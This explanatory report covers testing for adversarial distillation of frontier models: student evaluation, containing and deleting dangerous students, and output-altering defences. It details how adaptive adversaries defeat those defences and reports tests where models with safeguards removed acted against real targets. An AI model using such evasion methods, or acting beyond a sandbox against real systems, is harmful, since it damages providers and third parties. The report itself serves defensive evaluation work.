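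Anthropic tested its student models straight after fine-tuning, so its defences may prove weaker, and the mixed results in biology could change, once the students have gone through reinforcement learning. Anthropic could find out by giving the same students that further training and testing them again.

### Evaluating the students

Test questions may leak into the student's training through the adversary's prompts, the base model's original training data, or the teacher's answers, if the teacher has memorised a public test and reuses its problems. A leak through the teacher's answers is worse than one that raises every arm's score equally, because it raises only the scores of the arms that use that teacher. If 10% of the test questions leak this way and the student would otherwise have got half of them right, its score rises by 5 points, nearly as much as the benefit of the frontier model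 in the example above.

A student model that has seen a published test's questions during training usually does much better on that test than on new questions of the same difficulty. It may also give correct answers after reasoning that doesn't support them, or complete a question from its opening words. Searching the training data for exact matches will catch copied questions but not ones that the teacher model has rephrased.

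Developers often mark sensitive files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, so that training teams know to exclude them. This protection can fail. Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, admitted that it had repeatedly trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude. People had copied the files before the canary strings existed, and misconfigured filters had let them through for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

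The safest approach is to write new test questions after data collection has ended. Scoring the teacher requires sending these questions to the frontier model, so the evaluators should do it last, through an account the collecting team has never used, and under terms that forbid the provider from training on the questions. They should give the teacher and all the students the same tools, time and answer length.

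The team should test the student models both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The score after reinforcement learning is the measure of how much the adversary gained. The earlier score and pass@k help explain that result. If distillation has raised pass@128 but the final score hasn't changed, the team may have stopped reinforcement learning too soon.

### Repeating the runs

Two students trained the same way will score differently, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. With only one seed per arm, the evaluators can't tell whether a difference between arms is real or due to chance.

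Javaheri and colleagues report one score for each condition in the table above, but their paper includes some near-repeats elsewhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 64.6% in one comparison and 62.0% in another. The smallest Qwen student has a score of 41.6% after both stages in the table, but scored 40.6% in a separate experiment with nearly the same set-up. Scores therefore seem to vary by one to three points even when the adversary's resources stay the same. The half-point gains for two of the Qwen students could easily be noise, but the gains of six or seven points for the Llama and Gemma students are harder to explain that way.

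If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 4 points with one run per arm and about 2 points with five. Detecting a difference of half a point would take around 70 runs per arm, which is rarely worth the cost. A sensible plan is to run the small student many times to learn how much scores vary, and the large student at least three times in each of the two most important arms, the API arm and the best alternative.

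More seeds won't correct for a small test or an unlucky choice of prompts, so the evaluators should also report the uncertainty that comes from the number of test questions. Averaging several tests helps only if the tests differ. Minerva Math and MATH500 draw on the same collection of competition problems, so together they provide less independent evidence than two unrelated tests would.

A team may have used too few seeds if the ranking of the arms changes from one test to the next, or if the curve is irregular, for instance when a student trained on 20% of the data beats those trained on 5% and on 100%. The team should fix the number of seeds before the first run, because if it keeps adding runs until the result looks clear, it will eventually find a difference by chance.

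### Containing and deleting the student

A successful training test produces the kind of model that the provider is trying to stop adversaries from making. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu has already distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A student trained to test whether such skills transfer may be able to attack real systems and, without the teacher's safeguards, may rarely refuse to do so.

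No published protocol appears to cover how to store and delete these students, so evaluators have to borrow the controls that developers use for their own models. rud.is lists several from Anthropic's report, including two-person approval for access to weights, separate network segments, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Speed limits protect a student much less than its teacher because the student is smaller. At one megabyte a second, a 30-billion-parameter student of about 60 gigabytes would leave in 17 hours, while a 3-terabyte model would take 35 days. The student's computers should therefore have no outside connection.

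Tests of hacking skills need the same isolation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. rud.is reports that a model took action against real targets in ten of the runs. thezvi notes that Anthropic ran one evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company didn't notice until it reviewed its past tests. Before a student starts work, somebody should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The student should attack only simulated systems.

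The evaluators can also limit how dangerous the student becomes by starting with a small token allowance, testing for the dangerous skill after each stage of training, and stopping once the student passes the threshold the institution set in advance. In biology, they may prefer to train and test on a harmless task that requires similar skills. This is safer, but the result may not carry over to the dangerous task.

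Deleting the student means deleting its final weights along with the intermediate copies, backups and any small add-on files that can turn an ordinary open model into the student. Reinforcement learning also produces a large collection of the student's successful solutions, which someone who obtained them could use to train another model. The team should list all these files from the first day and keep them encrypted. On the agreed date, it should delete the files and destroy the encryption keys, and someone from outside the team should check the list.

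The evaluators should keep the scores, the training settings, the code and a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, so that others can check how they reached the result. They should give reviewers time to question the findings before deleting the student model, because nobody can test it again afterwards.

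## Testing defences that alter the model's outputs

A provider that cannot stop an adversary from collecting answers may still make those answers worse training data. It can summarise or rewrite the model's reasoning, or shift the model's choice of words. It can also add a hidden mark that helps it recognise a copy of the model later. Honest customers often receive the same altered text as the adversary, so evaluators have to measure how much a defence harms both those customers and the student model.

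### Summarising, shortening and rewriting

OpenAI and Anthropic already return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API also added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions and summarised the reasoning between tool calls.

Summaries of the model's reasoning make its work harder to check. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can obscure key steps or describe reasoning that never took place.

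A student model can still learn from summarised reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the summarised reasoning of three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student's accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, whereas training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. But the same student reached about 57% when trained on the full reasoning of an open model with 7 billion parameters. On this easy test, at least, an adversary could have done as well by downloading an open model and training on its reasoning.

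*DistillGuard* compared nine settings of simpler defences, using a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 10,000 prompts. The adversary sent each prompt once and trained the student on whatever response came back. The table gives the mathematics scores for four of the nine settings.

| What the provider did | Teacher's score, as users saw it | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
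| Nothing | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Paraphrased answers freely | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| Replaced 30% of answers with wrong ones | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 68.2% | 64.4% |
| Removed the working | 12.6% | 31.4% |

Giving wrong answers lowered scores by 18 points for honest users and by about one point for the student. With 500 test questions, differences of a few points between students could easily be noise. The paper's results table also leaves out the untrained student's score, so readers can't tell how much benefit the defences could have removed.

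Removing the working was the only defence that hurt the student badly, and it did not hurt the student's performance at programming at all. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is strange, because a correct final answer should still be correct without its working. The filter may have deleted or garbled many answers, in which case the student did badly partly because it trained on broken ones.

If evaluators measure only accuracy, rewriting the reasoning can seem to do users almost no harm. The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten text that the method's developers had released and found that its median length had fallen from 240 words to two. Users would still have got the right answer, but almost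 no explanation.

Hartman and colleagues tried a lighter edit that removes sentences where the teacher pauses or changes course, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The final answers stay the same, so the teacher loses no accuracy. Removing about 35% of the text lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score on competition mathematics from 20.9% to 15.8%. They also measured how noticeable the edits were, because an adversary that notices a defence can adapt to it.

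### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues introduced a more targeted defence, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Antidistillation sampling raises the probability of tokens that would be bad for a student to learn from. In simplified form, the new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\lambda h(y)},$$

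where $p(y)$ is the teacher's usual probability for token $y$, $h(y)$ is the estimated harm to a student, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence.

The provider doesn't know which student the adversary will train, so it estimates $h$ with a small stand-in model. It makes two copies of the stand-in, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better. Tokens that are more likely under the worse copy than under the better one get a high $h$.

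Suppose the teacher gives a sensible next word a 70% chance and a harmful one 30%, with $h = 0$ for the sensible word and $h = 1$ for the harmful one. The harmful word's chance rises to 41% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 54% at $\lambda = 1$. Honest users also see the harmful word more often, so a higher $\lambda$ tends to make both the teacher and the student worse. The defence is worth having only if the student gets worse much faster than the teacher.

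The drop in the teacher's accuracy understates what users lose. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but made the reasoning incoherent, with meaningless fragments or a switch into another language. This would matter to customers who need to check the reasoning, though it might not matter to those who only want the answer.

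### The same defence against stronger adversaries

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They kept the models and training set-up from the original evaluation and changed only the adversary.

The defence looks good against the original adversary, which sent each prompt once and trained on the answers as they arrived. When the teacher's accuracy falls by 20 points, from about 90% to 70%, the student's falls by roughly 40%, which leaves it worse than it was before training.

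The researchers then let the adversary tidy the collected text on its own computers, which requires no extra requests. This was enough to raise the student's performance above its untrained level at all five defence strengths tested.

Next they raised the number of queries allowed, so that the adversary could retry prompts the teacher had got wrong. With two requests per prompt, or 10,462 in total, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the defence's three weakest settings.

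Finally, they changed one part of the interface profile, letting the adversary write the start of the teacher's reply. This added about 5 points at every budget. At all five defence strengths, the student with the larger budgets came close to one trained on undefended answers.

The tests used small models and school mathematics, so the exact figures won't apply to a frontier model. The task also suits an adversary that retries, because every GSM8K question has a known answer. With prompts for legal advice or a software design, the adversary would find it harder to tell which answers to replace, and extra requests might help it less. But none of the changes required unusual resources, and a provider that had relied on the original test would have badly overestimated its protection.

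### The budget an honest user would need

Libon and colleagues also gave the adversary their matched-utility budget, the number of requests that an honest customer of the weakened service would need:

$$\text{query budget} = \text{data budget} \times \text{average attempts per correct answer}.$$

If the weakened teacher has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, a customer needs $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, attempts on average to get a correct answer. Getting correct answers to 5,231 prompts would therefore take about 7,500 requests.

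Questions differ in difficulty, though, which raises the figure. Suppose the teacher gets half of them right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of attempts is now 1.64, and the budget grows to about 8,600. Evaluators should therefore count attempts on each prompt rather than estimate them from the teacher's overall accuracy.

In the experiment, this budget let the student recover nearly all of its lost accuracy at the stronger settings, where the defence had damaged the teacher most. The researchers' estimate was also low, because they left out the prompts (fewer than 10% of the total) that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts.

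The rule stops a provider from getting credit for a defence that works mainly by making its product worse. When the defence was set much stronger, extra requests hardly helped the adversary, but the teacher solved only 67% of the prompts within 16 attempts, and few customers would pay for such a model.

One weakness of the rule is that many customers can't tell when an answer is wrong, so they would not retry. The rule measures what they would need to do to get the service they are paying for.

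### Passive and adaptive students

Allouah and colleagues kept the prompts, the interface and the number of requests fixed and changed only how the student learned. A passive student weights all the collected answers equally, while their adaptive student gives more weight to the answers that seem to help it most.

They tested antidistillation sampling alongside a cheaper defence of their own, which blends the teacher's word choices with those of a small model. The teacher again had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion. These are the GSM8K results:

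| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blending with a small model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. It lowered the adaptive student's score by only 5 points, with the same loss to the teacher. An evaluator who tested only the passive student would also have ranked the two defences in the wrong order, although they differed by only 2 points in the adaptive test.

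Results on competition mathematics were similar but noisier. The student scored 15% without a defence. Both defences reduced the passive student's score to 9%, while the adaptive student reached 13%.

The adaptive student made no new requests and rewrote nothing, so Allouah and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on what an adversary could recover. A stronger test would let the student combine this tactic with those Libon and colleagues used.

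They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how easily a reader could check the teacher's reasoning. Blending did better than antidistillation sampling on both sets of problems. A human rater, who did not know which defence had produced each text, scored 30 examples and mostly agreed with Claude's scores.

### Sparing honest users

A provider could alter its answers only for accounts it already suspects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes such a defence. When a detector flags a user, the provider adjusts the teacher's internal activations so that it writes in an unhelpful style, full of jargon, digressions or false starts, though its answers stay mostly correct.

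With a 12-billion-parameter teacher, students of 3 to 8 billion parameters lost roughly 6 to 12% of their accuracy on mathematics. The defence made the teacher take 18% longer to write its answers. In the same comparison, writing answers with antidistillation sampling took 3.6 times as long as writing them with no defence. Antidistillation sampling also left out the final answer in 19% of responses, compared with 1% for the altered styles.

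The students still did badly when the adversary lightly paraphrased the text before training them on it. But heavier clean-up made the text easy to learn from again, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge "limited robustness against a capable adaptive attacker".

The defence also depends on how much of the campaign the detector finds. When the provider altered half of the adversary's answers or fewer, the students did about as well as those trained on unaltered answers, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. If a provider has flagged 40 of an adversary's 100 equally busy accounts, altering their answers will probably make little difference. The researchers also did not measure the harm to honest customers whom a detector flags by mistake. Those customers would get worse answers without knowing why, and might find that harder to resolve than a closed account.

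*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* protects honest users' answers without needing a detector to identify adversaries. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and this method reuses those numbers when different accounts ask similar questions. A customer with one account still gets answers as good and as varied as before, but an adversary who spreads questions over many accounts gets answers that resemble each other, so the student model learns less from them.

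The teacher in this test had 397 billion parameters, far more than in the other studies. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student improved from 43.6% to 73.4% on GSM8K when trained on ordinary answers, but only to 62.7% when trained on linked ones, so it kept about 64% of its gain. A student specialised in mathematics kept about 74%.

But the training set contained ten wordings of every question, which gave the method many near-duplicates to use. An adversary with a larger data budget could ask more varied questions and might lose less. The paper acknowledges that the protection may weaken as an adversary's questions cover more subjects, and its experiments did not include a student trained for an adversary that had adapted to the method.

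### Marking outputs to recognise a copy

A hidden mark is meant to help the provider show afterwards that a rival trained a student model on its outputs, not to stop the student from learning. In a common scheme, which *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) develops further, a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. A student trained on the teacher's text learns to favour them too, but less strongly. The provider then counts the green tokens in the suspected student's output and calculates how likely that count would be if the student had no connection with the key.

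Suppose half of all tokens are green, and the suspect's output is 52% green. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, this means very little. In 10,000, a standard statistical bound puts the probability of such a result by chance at no more than

$$e^{-2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.02^2} = e^{-8},$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The provider does not need to know anything about the student's architecture.

Watermarks seem to carry over to student models. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three kinds of watermark passed into a 3-billion-parameter student trained on watermarked reasoning, and that all three were far above the detection threshold. Its test checks which token the student predicts at each point in the training text. A provider could run this test on a rival's open-weight model, but perhaps not on one it can reach only through an API.

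*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark can pass to a student that sees only the teacher's scores and none of its writing. This matters if an adversary uses the teacher as a grader. The mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

Marking can make the text worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026), which deals with marks in open-weight models, finds that a weaker mark improves the writing but is harder to detect.

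Evaluators should therefore judge a mark by how often its detector identifies a copy and how often it wrongly flags another model. They can run the detector on students trained on marked answers, students trained on an open-weight teacher's answers, and unrelated models. They should repeat the test after reinforcement learning. A positive result would not prove that a rival ran a distillation campaign, because a developer could pick up marked text from ordinary web pages.

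### Running the test

The evaluators should write down the adversary's two budgets and interface profile before they test a defence. They should also decide how much the adversary may do to the text it collects and whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones, since both assumptions can change the result.

They then need four students that start from the same model:

- one with no training on the teacher's answers;
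- one trained on undefended answers;
- one trained passively on defended answers;
- one trained on defended answers by a team that knows a defence is in place and has time to respond.

Suppose undefended answers raise the student's score by 20 points, defended answers raise the passive student's by 4, and the adaptive team's student gains 15. The defence has removed 25% of the gain, although the passive student's result alone would suggest 80%. People other than the defence's designers should also try to defeat it. All four students should go through the same reinforcement learning before the final comparison.

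To measure how much a defence harms honest users, the evaluators should run the defended teacher on a sample of ordinary customer tasks and record its accuracy, the number of attempts per correct answer, the waiting time, and readers' ratings of the reasoning. They should report these figures beside the student's loss at every strength of the defence. In Hartman and colleagues' tests, antidistillation sampling and removing sentences held the student to similar scores, 15.5% and 15.8%, but the teacher scored 53.7% with antidistillation sampling and 66.9% with the sentences removed.

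The provider should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the API or any part of the defence, because even a small internal change can matter. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in model in antidistillation sampling with one half its size and left the strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. After they reset the strength, the teacher recovered to 82%, and the adaptive student again reached 52%.

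## What suspected real cases show about the gain

Evaluators use the exercise to predict how much an adversary would gain from a teacher's outputs. Several Chinese companies have allegedly distilled American frontier models already, and anyone can test the models they have released. But it is hard to check the prediction against those models' scores, because a score reflects everything the developer did, including work that didn't involve a teacher.

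### The agencies' accusation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) is the most detailed official accusation. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued this joint advisory in September 2026. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They say that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They add that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The table gives examples for the other five.

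| Company | Models it allegedly improved | Some of the alleged teachers | Some of the skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
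| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Programming, multi-step tasks |

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. But scale shows how hard a company tried to get the data, and is weak evidence of how much its models learned. The agencies also say that distillation makes the companies' model development much faster and cheaper, but they give no figures.

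Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed teachers to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of those teachers came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 itself came out in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but this would not explain the dates they give. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These problems do not rule out that DeepSeek or Moonshot took something, but they make the advisory a poor basis for checking an exercise, because such a check depends on knowing which teacher's answers went into which student.

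The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Lambert judges from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. Both could be right if Moonshot took the data too late in K3's training to make much difference.

The US government has had one reason to describe the copies as weak and another to describe them as strong. In April, a State Department cable told diplomats to warn other countries about the risks of using distilled models. The cable described such models as comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but unable to match their full performance, according to Aaj TV's *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. That description helps to deter foreign buyers. The September advisory urges American companies to spend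 money on defences, which is easier to justify if the threat is larger.

### The replies

DeepSeek has denied only some of what it is accused of. Aaj TV reports that the company has said V3 learned from data collected by crawling the web, and that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Neither statement covers Claude or Gemini, or any model DeepSeek has trained since. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders have to take its word for what was in it. A company facing possible sanctions has a reason to deny the charge, whether or not it is true.

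Chinese officials both reject the accusations and defend the technique. In July 2026, after US officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies, the Ministry of Commerce said the threats lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. These officials speak for a government that wants to protect its companies from sanctions.

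The commerce ministry's other argument, unlike the point that distillation is common, bears on how much distillation helps. The ministry points to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models. A company that releases its model two months after an American one has had little time to collect the American model's answers and train on them. But it could have distilled that model's predecessor, and the US agencies treat fast development as a result of distillation, so the short interval can be used to support either side.

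The ministry's claim that there is no evidence is hard to sustain for distillation in general, because Chinese researchers have described doing it in print. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and building 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These admissions are better evidence that the companies and universities used American outputs than any accusation from a competitor, but they concern open research and don't show that a secret campaign produced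 a flagship model.

### The main reason or one of several

AsiaOne reports a disagreement over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with those developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement. The official works for a government that is restricting China's access to chips, and the other two have reason to credit the engineers they know.

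It isn't clear that the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that it had not changed much, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying it might be widening. Distillation could still have had a large effect by stopping the gap from growing as American companies bought more chips. But the evidence for that effect would be an unchanged gap, which is even harder to attribute to a particular cause than a narrowing one.

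The two sides may also disagree because they count the contributions in different orders. Distillation and reinforcement learning can strengthen each other, so the share of progress due to either one depends on which is counted first. Suppose a company's model would score 40 with neither, 50 with distillation alone, 55 with reinforcement learning alone and 72 with both. Distillation contributes 10 of the 32 points gained (31%) if it is counted first, and 17 (53%) if it is counted last. Two people could therefore correctly describe the same results, one calling distillation one factor among several and the other calling it the main reason. An exercise should count distillation last, because the adversary's best alternative to distillation already includes whatever it could do alone.

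Independent analysts mostly think distillation helps but is not decisive. Toner told the Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that the scale of their efforts suggested at least some benefit. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they follow American companies closely, and said that public information did not make its role clear. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and she was arguing for a broader security policy that also covers hacking and insider theft, which would have been harder to justify if distillation explained everything.

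Lambert, writing in Interconnects about the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, thought the gain depends on the company and the skill. He expected almost no effect on DeepSeek, but thought the much larger volume taken mainly by MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, and considered a set ten times larger very reasonable. He still would not call distillation crucial to what these companies' models can do.

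Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has come to account for more of a model's final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a company moves into a field where it has no training process of its own. His example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A company that is behind could collect some answers from a frontier model and fine-tune on them as a starting point, though it would still have much work to do. An exercise that tests only skills the adversary already has might therefore miss the largest gain.

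Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to get a student model started on reasoning. But he argues that people have exaggerated the effect, and that Chinese companies would not suffer greatly without this data.

Lambert has an interest too. He builds open models and has used other models' outputs to do it, so strict rules against distillation could make his work harder. His experience of that work also makes his judgement worth having.

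### What openly distilled models show

The best measurements come from models whose developers openly acknowledge distilling them. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with four students that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

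| Model | Parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH alone, even the smallest student would seem nearly a copy of its teacher, because it scores within 14 points of it. The gap is much wider on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The smallest student scores only about 9 points above chance on that test, while the teacher scores more than 46 points above chance.

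Epoch AI also estimates how much compute distillation saved. It calculates that a developer using pre-training alone would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students' scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. It finds the difference between the two figures suspicious and warns against relying on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size across several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several methods used, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much it reduced the tokens needed. OpenAI's smaller models provide further evidence. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require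 a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient. It calls its evidence patchy, but unlike the developers and governments, it is not a party to the dispute.

These figures do not apply directly to a covert adversary. The people who distilled R1 had its full reasoning, whereas API customers often get summaries. Epoch AI also says the students learned from R1's probabilities for each token, which would make the case even less like distillation through an API. But Epoch AI counts 800,000 written examples in its estimate of the data, and DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on those examples. Readers also can't calculate the gap recovered from the table, because it gives no score for the best alternative.

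### Why outsiders cannot separate the causes

According to CNAS, settling how much a particular company gained from distillation would require training its model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. This is the same comparison as in a training test, but with the real adversary's model and data. Analysts don't have the company's starting model, its private training data or the distilled answers, which are scattered across the American companies that served them. CNAS adds that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and probably more than $1 billion by 2027.

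A smaller version of the experiment might cost less. If the company used the answers only after pre-training, the experiment could start from a saved copy of the pre-trained model and repeat just the later stages. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of their pre-trained models, so outsiders might be able to get that copy. But the companies may also have used teacher outputs in pre-training, in which case the starting model would already contain some of the gain. Only the accused company is likely to have everything the experiment needs, and it has little reason to publish the result.

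Analysts sometimes try to infer distillation from what a model is good at. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern, since scientific and programming skills may be easier to extract. The same pattern would appear if a company with limited resources concentrated on economically useful skills. Lambert's comments in Interconnects suggest a third explanation, that Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

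Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In symbols, treating copying and priorities as rival explanations,

$$\frac{P(\text{copying} \mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{priorities} \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{copying})}{P(\text{priorities})} \times \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{copying})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{priorities})}.$$

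Suppose an analyst starts out thinking copying and priorities are equally likely explanations. If each would produce the pattern 80% of the time, the last fraction is 1 and the analyst has learned nothing. If copying would produce it 80% of the time and priorities 60%, the probability of copying rises only from 50% to 57%. A company can also do both, so even an analyst who was confident of the answer would not know how much each contributed.

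CNAS nevertheless thinks the gains must be substantial, because competent companies in a fierce market would be making a remarkable strategic error if distillation were not worthwhile. That is reasonable, but a teacher's answers are so cheap that even a small gain would justify buying them. If a company spends $200 million a year on computing power and $3 million on answers, the purchase breaks even once the answers are worth 1.5% of the computing budget.

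CNAS also cites two Chinese insiders. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. These remarks deserve some weight because they embarrass the speakers' own industry, but they don't show how large the gain is. Finally, CNAS notes that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data, so its companies may depend on American models instead, though they might also write more of that data themselves. CNAS's frank account of the measurement problem is more credible because it doesn't help CNAS's case that the US government should act without waiting for complete information.

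A sudden loss of access could provide better evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the argument of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as defences improve. Beren expects no great slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their defences in the autumn of 2026, which will soon test both predictions, though imperfectly. The distilling companies can go on using answers they have already stored, or move to less protected teacher models. AsiaOne reports that Washington also announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips in November, and a chip shortage would slow the same companies at the same time.

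### Checking an exercise against a case

A case can provide good evidence that a company took data. The most direct source is the provider's logs, but outsiders rarely see them and have to trust the provider's attribution. Models' outputs can also contain clues. Lambert explains that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because training on Claude's text teaches them clusters of words that often appear in it. Analysts also compare how often models use particular words and phrases. Epoch AI describes a comparison suggesting that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. However, Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models, and it is unsure how much weight to give the method.

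If a company is suspected of distilling a model, benchmarks can show how much its own model improved. That improvement is an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because the company could have kept its previous model. If the old version scored 50 and the new one, trained partly on the teacher's answers, scores 62, the new answers added at most 12 points, since the best alternative without them would have scored at least 50. If an exercise imitating that company with a similar amount of data finds a gain of 20 points, the evaluators should look for the reason. They may have set the best alternative too low, or the real company may have obtained less data than the provider believes or used it badly.

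The limit applies only to the gain from the newly collected answers. If the company had also trained the old version on a frontier model's answers, its total gain from distillation could exceed 12 points.

The case sets no matching lower limit on the gain, because the company may also have bought more chips, hired better researchers or improved its reinforcement learning between the two versions. An exercise that found a gain of 5 points would fit the case, but so would one that found none. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that, for the industry as a whole, the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role.

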